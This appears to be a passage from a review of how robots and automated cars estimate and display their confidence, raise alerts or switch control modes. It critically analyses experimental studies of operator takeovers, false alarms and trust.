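Hospital staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score of how ill the patient is. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, applied the same idea to wheeled robots. They used five "vitals":

- **Progress:** whether the robot is getting closer to its goal.
- **Jolts:** sudden vertical movements that could tip it over.
- **Position error:** whether two estimates of its position are drifting apart, as happens when the wheels spin but the robot is stuck.
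- **Speed:** whether it has stopped or is going too fast.
- **Laser noise:** how noisy its laser scanner's readings are.

A formula turns each vital into a number from 0 to 1, which they call the probability that the robot is "suffering". For a robot that has been stationary for *t* seconds, the speed formula is:

P(suffering) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (t − 2.5)))

This gives 0.10 after one second, 0.68 after three and 0.98 after five. The simpler position formula adds 0.2 for every second that the error keeps changing, so it reaches 1 after five seconds.

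Ramesh and colleagues chose these constants from preliminary experiments and from watching earlier robots, so a reading of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of robots in that state go on to fail. Designers also have to choose the vitals again for each machine. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) uses four, including changes in heading and in the voltage sent to the motors.

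Ramesh and colleagues calculate a single "health" score by combining the vitals into one probability P and adding up P × log P over a period of time. Zero is the healthiest score. If P is the average of the vitals, a robot in serious trouble on every measure would score as healthier than one in slight trouble. With natural logarithms, a P of 0.1 contributes −0.23 and a P of 0.37 contributes −0.37, but a P of 0.9 contributes only −0.09. Such misleading scores may be rare, because few faults push all the vitals up together, but an operator's display would be safer if it showed P itself.

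In tests, the robot drove itself through arenas with rough or sticky ground and bursts of laser noise. Average health over a run correlated with the time taken at −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on a real robot. Two of the vitals measure whether the robot is moving and whether it is getting closer to its goal, so a slow run would almost inevitably have low health, which makes these correlations less impressive. Averages over a whole run also can't show how soon the score responds when trouble begins.

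The second-by-second traces are more useful. The real robot's health fell sharply around the time the robot reached a high-friction mat and had trouble navigating. But health also dipped for about ten seconds in the easiest condition, while the robot slowed down near obstacles and planned a new route. The robot then carried on without help, so an operator would not have needed to take over during the dip.

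### Simulating how the task will end

Most of the vitals detect trouble that has already started. A robot can instead simulate the task and estimate the likely outcome, which is how the forecasts in the grid-world experiment were made. This method is part of a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) described an early form of the framework, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes it at length.

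The framework divides confidence into five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of the robot's planning algorithm, the accuracy of its model of the world, the match between its goals and the user's, and its past experience. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations for only the outcome and the planning algorithm. To calculate the outcome factor:

1. Simulate the task many times and score each result. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each grid-world task.
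2. Choose the lowest acceptable score.
3. Add up how far the good runs exceed that score, and divide by the total number of runs. This is the average gain, G.
4. Do the same for how far the bad runs fall short. This is the average loss, L.
5. Calculate confidence = (G − L) ÷ (G + L), which runs from −1 to 1.

In the grid world, a score above 0.75 became "very good confidence", one between 0.25 and 0.75 became "good", and so on down to "very bad".

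Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that robots with very different performance can get the same confidence value. Suppose one robot exceeds the acceptable score by 30 points in half its runs and misses it by 10 in the other half. Averaged over all runs, its gain is 15 points and its loss is 5, so its confidence is 0.5. Another robot exceeds the acceptable score by 10 points in 90% of its runs and misses it by 30 in the rest. Its average gain is 9 and its average loss is 3, so its confidence is also 0.5, and the display would describe both robots as "good".

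A variant of the formula counts only successes and failures, ignoring the size of gains and losses. It gives 0 for the robot that fails half the time and 0.8 for the one that fails a tenth of the time. This version is easier for an operator to interpret, but it doesn't show that the second robot's failures are worse.

The bigger weakness is the simulation. If it assumes dry floors, a robot about to cross a wet one will predict success with high confidence. The framework's model factor is meant to cover this, but it is one of the three factors without a detailed calculation. The robot can reassess the task along the way, as in the cardboard-box runs and the simulated deliveries of Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), but this only partly helps, because it has to reach the wet floor before it can detect the problem.

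### Checking the robot's assumptions

A robot's software works only under certain conditions. A program for moving blocks might assume that the gripper can reach them and that none are touching. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe a method that checks such assumptions while the robot works. The designers list the assumptions and write a small program to score each one from sensor data. A statistical model, trained on earlier attempts, then converts the scores into a probability:

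(score for assumption 1, …, score for assumption *m*) → P(success)

They demonstrated this with a simulated robot arranging nine blocks on a table, training the model on 47 attempts and testing it on another 19. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the model gave the success the higher probability about 92% of the time. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 8.6 percentage points on average. These results are promising, but both figures are rough because only seven of the test attempts were failures.

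The method can also show why confidence is low, which the slalom indicator couldn't do. At one point in an attempt, the robot's estimated chance of success was about 0.05, and the explanation showed that it would be 0.75 if a particular assumption about gripping held. A few steps later the assumption did hold, and the estimate rose to about 0.75. An operator could use this to decide whether to take over or wait.

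But the labels come straight from the software, and few operators would know what "setup grippable" meant. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested the explanations on users. The method also can't detect a broken assumption that the designers didn't list, so confidence could stay high when an unforeseen problem occurs.

### Uncertainty inside a learned controller

Many newer robots use a learned control policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Some policies work much like language models and produce movements as a series of tokens, or small units of output. For each token, the policy assigns a probability to every option. A common measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

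entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If the policy gives 99% to one option and 1% to another, entropy is 0.08. If it gives 50% to each, entropy is 1.

An entropy of 1 doesn't by itself show whether the robot needs help. Conformal prediction is a way of setting the threshold using past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot's language-model planner ask for help when it is unsure what to do next. A simple version for a robot choosing among several actions works like this:

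1. Collect cases in which the correct action is known, say 19 of them.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action.
3. To include the correct action at least 90% of the time, take the 18th smallest of the 19 results. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. In a new case, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
5. If one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

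With probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the robot acts. With 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, it keeps two actions and asks.

The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are poor, although the robot then asks more often. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, and it requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Sensor faults and unfamiliar places break that condition, and that is when an operator most needs a warning. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the calibration during use, from occasional human feedback. Its guarantee holds in the long run, which may not help in the first minute after a sensor fails.

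A guarantee that limits missed requests for help can still allow many unnecessary ones. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) set an entropy threshold that should miss no more than 20% of the steps at which a robot arm needed help. Under familiar conditions it met that target, catching 82% of them, but only 32% of the robot's requests were needed. The published figures imply that the robot asked for help at roughly 70% of steps and needed it at about 27%, so requests made at random would have been needed nearly as often.

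Karli and colleagues did much better with a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in the uncertainty across a series of tokens. It detected 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests for help were needed. But when they moved the objects or introduced new ones, it detected only 43%.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that signals from inside the policy are generally the easiest to obtain but the least direct evidence of success. They measure how closely a behaviour resembles what the policy has learned, so a failure that resembles learned behaviour can still get a high score. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 survey by Kim, Park and colleagues, lists "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the field's persistent gaps.

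### Why a good indicator can give mostly false warnings

Suppose we divide a robot's work into 1,000 short time windows, and the robot fails in 50 of them. An indicator gives a warning in 90% of the failing windows and 10% of the others. It therefore gives 45 true warnings (90% of 50) and 95 false ones (10% of 950). Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct.

This happens because there are so many more windows in which the robot is working well. The result depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

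| Failing windows | False-warning rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The last row implies that if engineers make the robot more reliable but don't change the indicator, a larger share of its warnings will be false.

The same arithmetic applies to the classifier from *INSIGHT*. The robot arm needed help at about 27% of steps, and the classifier's false-warning rate works out to about 7%. If the robot had needed help at only 5% of steps, the same detection and false-warning rates would make about 36% of the requests for help correct, instead of 80%. We can therefore infer little about how an indicator would perform on a mostly reliable robot from a test with frequent failures.

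A warning that is right a third of the time can still be worth having. In the example, the chance of failure is 32% when there is a warning, compared with 5% overall. The absence of a warning is even more informative, since only 5 of the 860 windows without one contain a failure, or about 0.6%. If the operator takes over at every warning, 45 takeovers are useful and 95 are needless, which is worthwhile if a failure does more than about twice as much harm as a needless takeover. This calculation leaves out the "cry wolf" effect.

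### The indicator's delay and the operator's

In the earlier example, the robot's reliability falls at 60 s, and an operator without an indicator takes over at 85 s. Suppose that an operator with one needs 7 seconds to notice a drop and press the button. A scripted indicator that drops at 60 s leads to a takeover at 67 s. If the robot calculates the reading from its position error and the display drops when the formula reaches its maximum, it drops at 65 s and the operator takes over at 72 s:

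takeover delay = indicator's delay + operator's delay = 5 + 7 = 12 seconds

This is still much better than 25 seconds. But the operator would have taken over at 85 seconds anyway after watching the robot's mistakes, so an indicator that takes more than 18 seconds to drop doesn't help.

Some of the indicator's delay is deliberate. Ramesh and colleagues found that a healthy robot's speed could be close to zero for up to three or four seconds, so a display that reacted after one second would give many false warnings. Operators face the same trade-off when deciding whether to wait for a second wrong turn. If the indicator waits for more evidence and the operator then waits to see whether the robot's driving confirms the drop in confidence, the delays add up, even though both guard against much the same error.

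*INSIGHT* shows a similar trade-off. Karli and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on experts' judgments of each step and another only on whether whole attempts succeeded. In failed attempts, the step-trained version triggered its first help request at step 5.6 on average, and the other at step 7.9. But the step-trained version also triggered requests at 4.7% of steps in successful attempts, compared with 0.8% for the other. Karli and colleagues counted steps from the start of the attempt rather than from when the trouble began, so part of the step-trained version's lead may come from early requests that weren't needed.

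The indicator also needs to show when the robot has recovered. After a takeover, the speed and progress vitals measure the operator's driving, so an operator who stops for five seconds to look around would push the speed reading to 0.98 even if nothing was wrong with the robot. The laser-noise reading doesn't have this problem. A robot could in principle also keep simulating the rest of the task, or keep calculating its policy's uncertainty, without acting on the results. These sources are better suited to deciding when to hand control back to the robot, provided it has enough computing power to keep them up to date.

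### Robots and people disagree about when help is needed

Even an accurate, fast confidence indicator may drop when the operator sees no reason to intervene. Michelle Zhao's dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), concludes that robots' uncertainty and people's judgments of when intervention is necessary are "only partially aligned". Its abstract doesn't give the size of the disagreement or describe how Zhao measured it.

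A robot can display high confidence in an action that will fail. If a policy assigns 99% probability to a grasp that will fail, its entropy is only 0.08 and the displayed confidence stays high, while a person watching may see at once that the gripper is in the wrong place.

A robot can also be uncertain when nothing is wrong. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that there are several good ways to grasp a cup. If the policy assigns a 50% probability to each of two grasps that both work, its entropy is 1, but an operator has no reason to intervene.

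Yuan and colleagues' system samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes those results in words. It then asks a vision-language model which result matches the instruction, always including "none of the above" as an option. The system uses conformal prediction to decide which answers to keep. If several remain, the robot asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over. This distinction would be useful on an operator's screen, because a single confidence figure can't show whether the robot needs clarification or manual control.

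People's judgments aren't a perfect standard either. In the robot-arm study where people stepped in when progress stalled, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. For the *INSIGHT* labels, an expert marked a step as needing help if the robot's action didn't contribute to the task, a judgment that Karli and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Their accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement with one way of judging progress.

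Zhao's dissertation proposes calibrating robots' requests for help to people's preferences, which should reduce requests that seem pointless. However, a robot tuned to ask only when people think it needs help could fail to report faults they can't see, such as a laser scanner that has become noisy while the video still looks normal. An indicator is most valuable in those cases, so designers should also test it against the robot's actual failures. They would need to test whether the person's help improves the outcome too, since *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) notes that the value of help varies with the situation.

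## Should the robot show its confidence, raise an alert or switch by itself?

When a robot calculates that it may need help, it can lower a confidence gauge on the operator's screen, send an alert or switch modes by itself. All three designs can use the same calculation, but they differ in who has to notice the problem and who decides how to respond.

| Design | Who must notice | Who decides | What can go wrong |
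| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous indicator | The operator | The operator | A busy operator misses the drop |
| Alert | The robot's software | The operator | The alert comes late, comes for no reason or doesn't come |
| Robot-initiated switch | The robot's software | The software, though the operator may be able to reverse it | The operator isn't ready, or disagrees and switches back |

Suppose again that the robot's reliability falls at 60 s, while the operator is busy with the cards. If the robot immediately switches itself to manual control, nobody is driving it until the operator picks up the joypad. Switching to autonomous mode needs no response from the operator, so robot-initiated switching should work better for returning control to the robot than for giving it to the operator.

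### A robot that learned when to ask

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* reports the most useful test of alerts. Twenty participants, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site autonomously. If it got stuck or kept covering the same ground, they could send it to a point on the map, after which it resumed exploring. Throughout, they accepted or rejected the labels the robot had given to objects in images.

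Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order. One had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert if it moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or if the explored area didn't grow for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to send alerts, using the robot's recent movement and progress and a map of nearby obstacles. The policy's neural network makes two predictions, each between 0 and 1:

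- **Autonomy:** how much progress the robot will make if nobody intervenes.
- **Helpfulness:** how much progress will follow if a person intervenes.

These predictions serve as extra training targets and don't trigger alerts directly. A separate part of the network estimates the long-term reward for sending an alert and for carrying on without one. In practice, most alerts came when predicted autonomy was low, and in those cases alerts were more frequent when predicted helpfulness was high.

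The researchers trained the policy on simulated exploration, with artificial operators modelled on the people in the earlier tunnel experiment. An alert that led to an intervention and then to progress earned this reward:

reward = 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^(−increase in explored area))

Even a tiny increase scores about 6, so help that comes just before progress scores well whether or not it caused the progress. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with the intervention, which suggests the help was usually worthwhile, at least when simulated operators responded immediately.

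The results with real people were good:

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

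The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds, and 19% more than without alerts. Workload was also lower than in either of the other conditions. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in trust and recovery time were not.

Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with fixed thresholds and about seven with the learned policy. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. So the learned policy mainly reduced unsuccessful alerts and didn't prompt more successful interventions. It's less clear how this added 82 m² of explored area. The alerts may have come earlier, or participants may have chosen better points when the robot interrupted them less often.

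The experiment can't show whether people helped sooner after trouble began, because recovery time was measured from the alert. The fixed rules triggered an alert only after at least 10 seconds, so the learned policy could have been faster. The experiment also couldn't measure how long people took to hand back control, because the robot resumed exploring by itself.

A simpler rule sent an alert whenever predicted autonomy was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. In the simulated tests, it achieved nearly 60% of the learned policy's gain in area over fixed thresholds. Operators would also find it much easier to understand, but the researchers didn't include it in the experiment with real people.

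The experiment shows that well-chosen alerts can work better than either more frequent alerts or no alerts, which gives some support to Yanco's advice to give feedback only during failures. It doesn't show that they work better than a continuous confidence indicator, because none of the three conditions had one.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers who study alerts distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means not acting or checking for trouble while there is no alert. This meaning of reliance is narrower than leaving the robot in autonomous mode. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

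In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of student pilots as they flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Some had an audio alert that was always right. Others had one that was 60% reliable, with either three false alarms and one miss or three misses and one false alarm.

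| Measure | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time from alert to first look, when busy | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alert often missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no alert, who spent 13% of their time on them, but they looked immediately when an alert sounded. Pilots who had many false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. On average, they took about 23 seconds to respond. In the earlier example, an operator who took that long to respond to an alert at 60 s would take over at 83 s, compared with 85 s without an alert.

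Most of these comparisons involved only seven or eight pilots per group, and each pilot received few alerts. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used many more alerts in a laboratory task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. For one group, the aid never missed a failure, but 32 of its 72 alerts were false. These students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but their tracking error during silent periods was roughly double that of students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid.

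False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. This is a concern for teleoperation because 56% of the alerts in the false-alarm group were correct, and on a robot that rarely fails, even a fairly accurate indicator's alerts would be correct less often.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage than misses because people notice them immediately, while a miss can pass unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a drone collision-avoidance task with 68 participants. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount. Compliance was lower with the aid that gave more false alarms, and reliance was lower with the one that missed more problems, as the original theory predicts. This suggests that differences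 in how noticeable the errors were explain part of the earlier result, but because the study compared two faulty aids, it doesn't rule out some effect of false alarms on reliance.

Operators will usually notice a robot's unnecessary alerts more easily than its failures to raise a needed one. An operator who stops checking labels to answer an unnecessary alert knows that it wasted their time. If the robot explores the wrong tunnel without raising an alert, the operator may never find out.

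### Adding alerts to a gauge

Alerts can also supplement a continuous indicator. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, analysed data from 116 people who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone judge the image or inspected it themselves. A gauge always showed the drone's reliability, which fell from 90% to 50% when a storm began.

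Four of the five groups also received a cue when they relied too much on the drone. The software gave this cue if a participant chose the drone's judgment at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, even though a person would probably do better than the drone.

The group with only the gauge inspected 15% of images manually before the storm and 22% during it, which wasn't a significant difference. In the group that saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. The groups given a warning sign, a falling tone or a cartoon drone showed smaller effects, and none of them made significantly more manual inspections during the storm than the gauge-only group.

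Manual inspections during the storm were 86% accurate, so the extra ones should have helped:

- **Gauge only:** 0.78 × 50% + 0.22 × 86% = 58% expected accuracy.
- **Gauge and message:** 0.37 × 50% + 0.63 × 86% = 73% expected accuracy.

The actual figures were 60% and 72%. The improvement is about as large as you would expect from more manual inspection, although accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups.

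The drone experiment doesn't show whether gauges work, because every group had one. Participants also never learned the correct answers, which made it hard to discover that a low reading meant more mistakes. In the slalom, where operators had money at stake and clearer evidence of the robot's errors, they did respond to the indicator. The message in the drone experiment was close to an instruction to choose differently, so people may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone.

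Another weakness is that 78 of the 194 participants didn't get far enough in the task, which left groups of 18 to 29 people. If the cues affected who got that far, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

### Predicting who needs a cue

The pothole software waited for a pattern of bad choices. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to prevent such choices by predicting them. Their participants read distorted text, as in the tests that websites use to detect bots, and could leave each image to an AI system. For each image, the software takes these steps:

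1. Estimate the AI system's chance of success.
2. Predict, from the person's earlier choices, how likely they are to use the AI system with and without a display of its confidence.
3. Calculate the gap between the chance of use and the chance of success in each case.
4. Show the confidence if doing so narrows the gap by enough.

In one case, the AI system had an 85.4% chance of success. The software predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would use the AI system if they saw its confidence, and a 34.9% chance if they didn't. Showing the confidence would reduce the gap between the chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the software showed it. The person correctly chose the AI system.

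People's decisions got worse as the software left out more confidence displays at random, but hardly suffered when it chose which ones to leave out. However, the data for the group with random omissions came from an earlier collection, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two conditions.

The predictions can also be wrong. One person had just watched the AI system fail three times in a row and had stopped using it. The software still predicted about a 96% chance that the person would use it, with or without the display, and showed nothing. The person then did a task themselves that the AI system would have got right.

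The method would need a further change to work for robots, because it doesn't account for how well the operator would do. If a robot has a 60% chance of getting through a doorway and the operator has a 90% chance, the operator should steer every time. Under the method, the goal would instead be for the operator to trust the robot with 60% of such doorways.

### Should a robot interrupt a busy operator?

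A second task makes people less likely to step in. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, participants who also had to follow a moving ball with a mouse interrupted the robot at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in the researchers' previous experiment, which had no second task. The two rates come from separate groups, but the difference is in the direction we'd expect from divided attention.

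The model fitted to 11 participants gives a more detailed picture. On a difficult item, the chance that a person leaves the robot alone is:

P(leave alone) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.2 × trust + 0.4 × engagement − 2.7)))

Engagement runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how well the person is doing at the second task. With trust at 7, the chance is 87% when engagement is 8 and 57% when it is 4.

The robot's best use of this information depends on the scoring. The team gained 3 points if the robot collected an item by itself, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if it asked for help and gained nothing if the person interrupted. The robot succeeded with 75% of difficult items, so an uninterrupted attempt at one was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Ignoring points from the second task, asking is better when the chance that the person won't interrupt is below 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80%. The robot should therefore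 carry on in the first case and ask in the second.

This means the robot asks for help when the operator is already paying attention to it, and carries on when they are absorbed in something else. The researchers' full policy followed a similar pattern. In a test with five people, too few to support firm conclusions, it led to 16 interruptions, compared with 23 for a robot that never asked, and the median score rose from 57 to 65.75.

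The policy also depends on the penalty for failure being small. If the penalty were 10 points instead of 4, an uninterrupted attempt would be worth −0.25 points, and the robot should always ask about difficult items. A delivery robot that is unsure about crossing a road shouldn't go ahead just because its operator is busy.

### When the robot changes the mode itself

Chiou and colleagues tested a program that can switch a robot between autonomous mode and manual control when the robot's current speed differs too much from the expected speed given by its route planner. The operator gets an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice when the mode changes.

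In the simulated arena, 16 people used a version in which either they or the program could switch between autonomous and manual control. They finished faster and reported a lower workload (33.2 against 43.6) than when only they could switch. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". But they had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

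The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run. When only the program could switch, it did so about three times per run, and people still finished faster than when only the operator could switch, which operators did about ten times per run. Many of the operators' switches were therefore probably unnecessary.

A later experiment with 12 people and a real robot in an office building was less encouraging. It was a better comparison because each person tried every control mode and the researchers varied the order.

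| Who could switch | Time to finish | Switches per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (manual control only) | 366 s | 0 |
| Operator only | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Operator or program | 350 s | 15.1 |

Operators were significantly faster when they could switch modes themselves than under manual control. Letting the program switch modes too brought no clear benefit, and the number of switches rose significantly. The program made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches, so operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when only they could switch. We'd expect an increase like this if operators reversed most of the program's decisions. Chiou and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict for control.

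Some conflict between operator and program seems hard to avoid when the program switches control based mainly on the robot's speed, because the robot stands still both when the operator stops to study the camera image and when the operator has forgotten it. The program could announce a switch a few seconds in advance and let the operator cancel it, though this would add a small delay and another message to attend to.

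### Does practice reduce the conflict?

In 2021, Chiou and colleagues studied how people adapt to a robot that can switch by itself. Ten people decided alone when to switch, and another ten shared the decision with the program. Each person completed five runs with a simulated robot and, after every run, rated their trust in the robot, trust in themselves and shared understanding with the robot. Shared understanding was measured with two statements, about whether they had perceived the robot's intentions accurately and whether it had perceived theirs.

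| Rating out of 5, first run to fifth | Operator only | Operator or program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 to 4.55 | 4.60 to 4.90 |
| Trust in themselves | 4.15 to 4.70 | 3.75 to 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 to 4.70 | 4.15 to 4.80 |

The increases were statistically significant only in the group that shared the decision, but the other group's ratings rose only 0.1 to 0.2 points less. The results show that people became more comfortable with the shared system, but this is weak evidence that sharing the decision builds trust or understanding faster.

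Within the group that shared the decision, people who reported that they and the robot understood each other better made fewer switches themselves (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). They may have learned when the program would act and stopped duplicating or reversing its decisions. But the group had only ten people, and the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, from roughly −0.91 to −0.05. The cause could also run the other way, since people whose runs went smoothly had less reason to switch and more reason to report good understanding.

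## Do pilots and drivers take over sooner with such displays?

Few teleoperation experiments have timed takeovers, so the closest evidence comes from flight and driving simulators. In some of these experiments, people who were shown the automation's uncertainty made safer decisions and took over more smoothly. It is less clear that they took over sooner. One 2013 driving experiment found that they did, but later ones found little or no difference.

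### Pilots who changed their minds

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continually updated information on the aid's confidence and how it had changed over time.

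Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. A pilot who has only an overall reliability figure has no reason to treat one warning differently from the next, like the operator in the earlier example who knew only that the robot got 80% of its turns right.

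These results concern the quality of decisions, not their speed. The aid also only gave advice, so a pilot who rejected it didn't have to take over from a machine. The reversals are still relevant to robots, because a needless takeover does less harm if the operator soon realises the mistake and hands control back.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, displayed a stylised uncertain face in a simulated car's instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Participants did other tasks while the car drove itself. When the automation failed, those who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time the car would take to hit something at its current speed). They also understood the situation better and trusted the automation more.

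Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show the car's uncertainty. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the bars took over faster than a control group, even though they could look away from the road and do other tasks for longer. This is the clearest evidence of faster takeovers in these experiments. But the bars also lowered drivers' trust in the car, which *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts with the higher trust in Beller and colleagues' experiment.

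Kunze and colleagues' own experiment suggests how both results could be right. In it, 34 people spent 20 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, travelling along a motorway at 70 mph through fog of varying thickness. They had a visual search task to do on a tablet. Half also had a display showing an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear weather to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. During the drive, an experimenter repeatedly asked the drivers to rate their trust in the system as a percentage.

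The fitted model implies that trust was about 48 percentage points lower in the thickest fog than in clear weather among drivers with the display, but only about two points lower among those without it. A display like this could therefore appear to lower trust if researchers measure trust mostly in fog, and to have little effect if they measure it mostly in clear weather. The weather during measurement can't fully explain why trust rose with Beller and colleagues' symbol. A face may also encourage trust in a way that bars and heartbeats don't.

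The slalom indicator may have had a similar effect on trust, which the researchers' single total for each run could have hidden.

### A quarter of a second

Near the end of the drive, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead. Drivers in both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before their car would have hit it.

| Average | No display | Heartbeat display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from request to first response | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
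| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Effort, out of 7 | 3.71 | 5.53 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the first. Drivers with the display therefore had safer and smoother takeovers, but weren't detectably faster.

At 70 mph, the display's effect on the quality of takeovers is hard to separate from any effect on their speed. Suppose two drivers brake in a straight line at a steady 3.5 m/s², one after 2.36 s and the other after 2.09 s. The first stops about 5 m from the obstacle and the second about 14 m from it, with minimum times to collision of about 1.8 and 2.8 s. Braking about a quarter of a second earlier, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably, could thus account for most of the difference in safety. The real drivers also steered, so this shows only that the explanation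 is possible.

Other evidence suggests that drivers with the display were better prepared. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by 22 percentage points from the previous 40 seconds, and the share spent looking at the road rose by 22 points. The other group's attention didn't change significantly. In a surprise test partway through the drive, drivers with the display also answered 68% of questions about the surrounding traffic correctly, compared with 49% for the others. Such knowledge matters because a driver can respond quickly without understanding the traffic, a point made in *ELI*, a paper on a conversational driving interface.

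The experiment doesn't show whether a display alone would prompt a takeover. Kunze and colleagues timed responses from the takeover request, which came after the heartbeat had been at its highest rate for 40 seconds. They also calculated the displayed heart rate directly from the simulated visibility, so the display never gave a false reading.

The display also took attention, accounting for 12% of drivers' looking time before the request. Drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze (2019) argues in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* that drivers must look directly at such displays and are likely to miss changes when busy.

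Interrupting a driver's other task may work better than relying on a display alone. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes an experiment with 215 people who watched videos while a simulated car drove itself. A continuous uncertainty display distracted them when used alone, and their monitoring improved most when the researchers also interrupted the video. This agrees with the drone inspection experiment, in which people relied less on an unreliable drone when a message accompanied the gauge.

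### When the car gives no warning

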